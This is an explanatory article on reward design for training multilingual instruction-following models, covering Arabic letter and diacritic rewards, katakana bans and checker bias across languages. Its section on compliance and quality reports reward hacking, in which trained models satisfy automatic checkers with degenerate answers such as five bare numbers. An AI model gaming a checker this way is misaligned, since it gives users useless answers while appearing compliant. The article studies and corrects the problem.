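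The cut-off is another problem in multilingual training. Pyatkin and colleagues set it at 7, roughly the reward model's average score. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that a single cut-off can accept far more answers in some languages than in others. In a language where almost every answer passes, the compliant answers to a prompt get the same extra point, so the reward model no longer helps separate the good ones from the bad. A separate cut-off for each language would reduce this problem.

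It is also unclear how well training on English constraints would prepare a policy for a ban on accents. Leaving all capitalization constraints out of training barely affected IFEval scores, while leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered scores more, so some skills transfer between constraint types better than others. Training on a number range that did not overlap with the test range also gave worse results, so training on requests for exactly three ñs may not fully prepare a policy for requests for exactly nine.

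### VerIF: code for some constraints and a judge for others

Most real prompts also contain requests that no program can check. *VerIF* uses code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. The code gives 1 if the answer meets all of these constraints and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B scores the rest the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

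In a preliminary test, the researchers had each method choose the better of two answers. When the worse answer violated only constraints of the first kind, code chose correctly in 60.6% of cases and QwQ in 31.5%. When it violated only constraints on style or content, QwQ chose correctly in 48.1% of cases and code in 13.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so ties presumably counted as errors.

A ban on katakana would go to QwQ because it isn't a rule about length, format or keywords, but code should check it, since a few lines are enough. A developer can fix this by adding scripts, letters and diacritics to the types of rule that code handles. Averaging the scores would still give a stylish answer with katakana half the reward if code checked the ban and QwQ checked only the style.

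The training data contained about 22,000 English instructions. After training, Tulu 3 SFT's strict IFEval score rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. The second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, lost about one point on AlpacaEval 2. The judge model may have prevented the loss of quality seen with IF-RLVR, although the starting models and data also differed.

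*VerIF* claims that this English-only training carries over to other languages. Its evidence is that Tulu's first-turn score rose from 67.3% to 79.4% on Multi-IF, a test with conversations in several languages. The published scores combine all the languages. Unless English makes up a large part of the test, a 12-point gain is too big to come from English alone, so some transfer is likely. But the combined score doesn't show whether every language improved, or whether the policy learned to avoid particular letters or scripts.

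### Jais 3: program rewards for Arabic letters and diacritics

The most relevant experiment is in *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras Systems and Inception. It describes six Arabic-centred language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Their training included rules such as using an exact number of hamzas (the sign for a glottal stop) or shaddas (the mark that doubles a consonant).

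Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the models on about 43,000 Arabic prompts with checkable constraints. Another model wrote the answers, retrying each prompt until an answer passed every checker. A judge model also checked for answers that met the constraint but ignored the request, which was the most common reason for rejection. This training can give GRPO some correct answers to reinforce, even for rare letters.

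For reinforcement learning, the team wrote prompts with 20 families of Arabic-specific constraints, or 21 for the largest model. Some count letters or diacritics. Others require a certain form of a word, such as the dual or the feminine, which the checker looks up in a list of correct answers. The team also translated existing English prompts, but the translations often no longer matched their checkers. Some asked for an Arabic keyword while the checker still searched for the English one. The team repaired or dropped the mismatched items.

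The reward starts with s, the share of constraints that the answer meets, and subtracts four penalties, each between 0 and 1:

reward = s − 0.4 × repetition − 0.3 × too short − 0.1 × too long − 0.2 × wrong script.

The wrong-script penalty grows with the share of Latin letters in an Arabic answer, or Arabic letters in an English one. It doesn't apply to code. The penalty only subtracts points, so an answer can't earn any just by being in the right script. A similar penalty for Japanese would detect stray Latin or Arabic letters, but a ban on katakana would still need its own checker, because katakana is part of normal Japanese.

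Four caps then limit the reward for serious failures, whatever the answer scores otherwise:

| Failure | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Extreme repetition | −0.5 |
| Answer cut off at the length limit | −0.25 |
| Substantial use of the wrong script | 0 |
| All constraints met, but far too short | 0.2 |

Suppose a request calls for at least 60 words, and an answer meets all the other constraints in 15 words. The penalty for being too short is the square of the missing share, (45/60)² ≈ 0.56, so the formula gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.56 ≈ 0.83. But the answer has less than a third of the required length, so the cap reduces its reward to 0.2. A full-length answer that meets one of two constraints gets 0.5, so it ranks higher.

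A separate reward for restoring diacritics in plain Arabic text gives partial credit. The program compares the diacritics on each letter with a reference. Letters count for 75% of the score, whole words for 20% and diacritics at the ends of words for 5%. In a sentence of four words and 20 letters, one wrong diacritic in the middle of a word gives 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.91. If the model changes the letters themselves, it gets 0. With partial credit, GRPO can still favor better answers when none is perfect.

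Before this comparison, the program converts the text to NFKC, a Unicode form that, unlike NFC, also replaces variant characters with their standard versions, for example half-width katakana with ordinary katakana. *Jais 3* describes this step only for the diacritics task. Applying it to every constraint could cause errors, because some constraints in the team's own benchmark depend on which variant of a character the answer uses.

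### Does the Arabic improvement generalise?

The team tested the models on AraIFBench, a new benchmark with 1,000 tasks. Almost half of its 1,140 constraints are specific to Arabic. During reinforcement learning, the largest model's strict accuracy rose from 83.7% to between 94% and 95%. It rose from 82.6% to between 93% and 96% on constraints about diacritics, and from 68.8% to between 95% and 99% on constraints about word forms.

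These results show that program rewards can teach a model letter and diacritic rules outside English. They are less useful for comparing Jais with other models, because training used the benchmark's own checkers for the Arabic-specific constraints, though not its prompts. IFEval-Ar, an Arabic version of IFEval, is better for that comparison.

| Model | AraIFBench | IFEval-Ar |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 3, 0.9B | 91.1% | 71.3% |
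| Jais 3, 7B | 91.6% | 80.2% |
| Jais 3, 375B | 93.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.1% | 72.3% |

Even the smallest Jais model beats all three commercial models on AraIFBench, but it comes last on IFEval-Ar, where the largest Jais model is behind two of the commercial models. Much of the Jais models' lead on AraIFBench therefore probably comes from training on the same kinds of constraint.

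A separate experiment with the 3.7-billion-parameter model gives better evidence on transfer between languages than Multi-IF does. One version trained first on instruction following, using only Arabic prompts. During that stage, its scores on the Arabic and English versions of IFEval each rose by 5.5 points, but its score on GSM8K, a set of English maths problems, fell by 12 points. Later maths training recovered little of that loss. A version that trained on all the tasks together ended with no such loss. Each version was trained only once, but a developer would be wise to mix letter rules with other tasks.

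AraIFBench doesn't measure whether the answers are useful. The caps on length and repetition remove some easy ways to cheat, but no part of the instruction-following reward checks whether an answer is about the right subject. If a question about banking asks for exactly three commas, a fluent Arabic paragraph about cooking could get full marks as long as it has three commas.

### When compliance lowers the quality of the answer

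*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on IFBench. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a good explanation. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the response, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker accepted this, but three judge models gave it an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the original explanation.

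The researchers then trained five model configurations with IF-RLVR. Average compliance rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but average quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Among answers that failed the checker before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by about two points.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a constraint can rule out the best answer. The ratings also measure only how well the response answers the request without the constraint, so a judge may mark down something odd that the constraint requires. For example, under a katakana ban, りずむ ("rhythm" written in hiragana) would look like a mistake to anyone who didn't know about the ban. But this can't explain responses such as keyword lists or five bare numbers.

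To correct the problem, Yoon and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The first factor is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which the checker measures. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which IF-RLVR leaves out. Adding a reward for probable text could encourage repetition, because the most probable text is often repetitive.

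Their method, CALIF, therefore rewards answers whose probability falls within a range. Before training, the policy writes one answer to the request with the constraint and one without it. A frozen copy of the policy then calculates each answer's average log-probability per token, given only the request. These two values are usually the lower and upper limits of the range. During training, an answer below the range keeps the checker's reward, and one inside it gets an extra 0.1 if it met at least one constraint. An answer above the range gets 0.

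The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Compliance | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only (IF-RLVR) | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker and a reward for probable text | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF preserved quality but kept only about a third of the improvement in compliance. Over all five configurations, compliance rose to 34.64%, a gain 43% as large as the one with IF-RLVR, and quality was 4.59. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original policy did much worse. When it was strong enough to preserve Qwen's quality, compliance rose by less than one point.

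Yoon and colleagues don't report results by language. CALIF has one clear advantage for multilingual training, which is that it sets its limits separately for each prompt. A constant shift in probability between Japanese and English would therefore not matter, although it does matter for the fixed cut-off in IF-RLVR's mixed reward.

A katakana ban might still cause problems for CALIF. The policy's first attempt at the constrained prompt sets the minimum probability for the bonus, and that attempt would usually contain katakana, as most answers in M-IFEval did. An answer that spells the same loanwords in hiragana would probably fall below the minimum and miss the bonus. It would still get the checker's reward, so training would favour it over a violation. The bonus would go to compliant answers that read more naturally, perhaps because they replace the loanwords with native Japanese words.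 CALIF also assumes that the original policy already answers ordinary requests well, which is more doubtful for lower-resource languages.

### Checkers can be less accurate in some languages

Program rewards also depend on a checker that works equally well in every language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) tested this with mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. Three models wrote eight answers to each of 80 problems per language. A simple checker accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly, and a more careful program identified which answers were correct.

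The simple checker rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. The measure of spread, called verifier language bias (VLB), is the highest rate minus the lowest:

VLB = 0.642 − 0.073 = 0.569.

Almost all of the rejected Japanese answers had the number in angle brackets, as in <18>. For the other two models, the most correct answers were rejected in English, again mainly because of formatting. The errors depended on how each model formatted its answers, so a developer can't assume that a lower-resource language will always have the highest error rate.

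The checker accepted no wrong answers, so Youden's index, J, equals the share of correct answers it accepted, about 0.36 in Japanese and 0.93 in Chinese. According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, training would still push the policy towards correct answers in both languages, but more weakly in Japanese. In a training run with such a checker, the policy's true accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the difference in errors between languages remained large.

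Exact matching is a deliberately weak checker, and a program that compares only the numbers would have accepted most of the answers it rejected. But letter rules could have a similar problem. A developer who tests a katakana checker on a few standard sentences might never notice that it wrongly rejects らーめん. When Zhou and colleagues gave the exact-match checker a fixed set of prepared answers, its error rate was about 71% in all three languages. The error rate differed between languages only on answers from real policies.

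VLB requires care when there are many languages, because the gap between the highest and lowest rate tends to grow by chance as more languages are added. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of compliant answers in every language, and a researcher tests 100 answers in each. The expected VLB is about 0.07 with three languages and 0.16 with 30, although the true value is zero. The rate for each language, with its margin of error, is more informative.

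### Checklists and multilingual graders

In all these experiments, the developers knew which constraints each prompt contained, but in ordinary conversations the constraints first have to be identified. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF) has a language model turn the prompt into a checklist, as in Soft-RLVR, but code, rather than the judge model, answers some of the questions. For example, code could answer "Is the answer free of katakana?"

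A checklist gives the script rule its own question, so a fluent style can't hide a violation. But the model that writes the checklist can leave out the rule, send it to the judge model when code would be more reliable, or write a faulty program. In *VerIF*, Qwen2.5-72B wrote the checking code, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read it. However, those programs checked only length, format and keywords, and code that checks accents or katakana can fail in more ways.

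Another option is to train the grader on more languages, as *mR3* does with reward models that cover 72. Broader coverage could make judgments of general quality more reliable outside English, but it is weak evidence that a grader can check rules about which characters a response may use. *mR3* uses the benchmark MM-Eval, which doesn't test explicit bans on accents or katakana.

### Translating the answer before grading it

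A developer could also translate each answer into English and give it to an English reward model, but translation removes the evidence needed to check letter and script rules. The katakana word リズム and its hiragana spelling りずむ both become "rhythm", and "années" and the unaccented "annees" both become "years". An answer that follows the rule and an otherwise identical one that breaks it may therefore become the same English text, leaving the reward model no way to rank them.

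Translation can also make it harder to grade general quality reliably, as the comparison of two translation systems in M-RewardBench showed. A developer who uses translation to judge whether an answer is accurate or helpful still has to run the checker on the original text.
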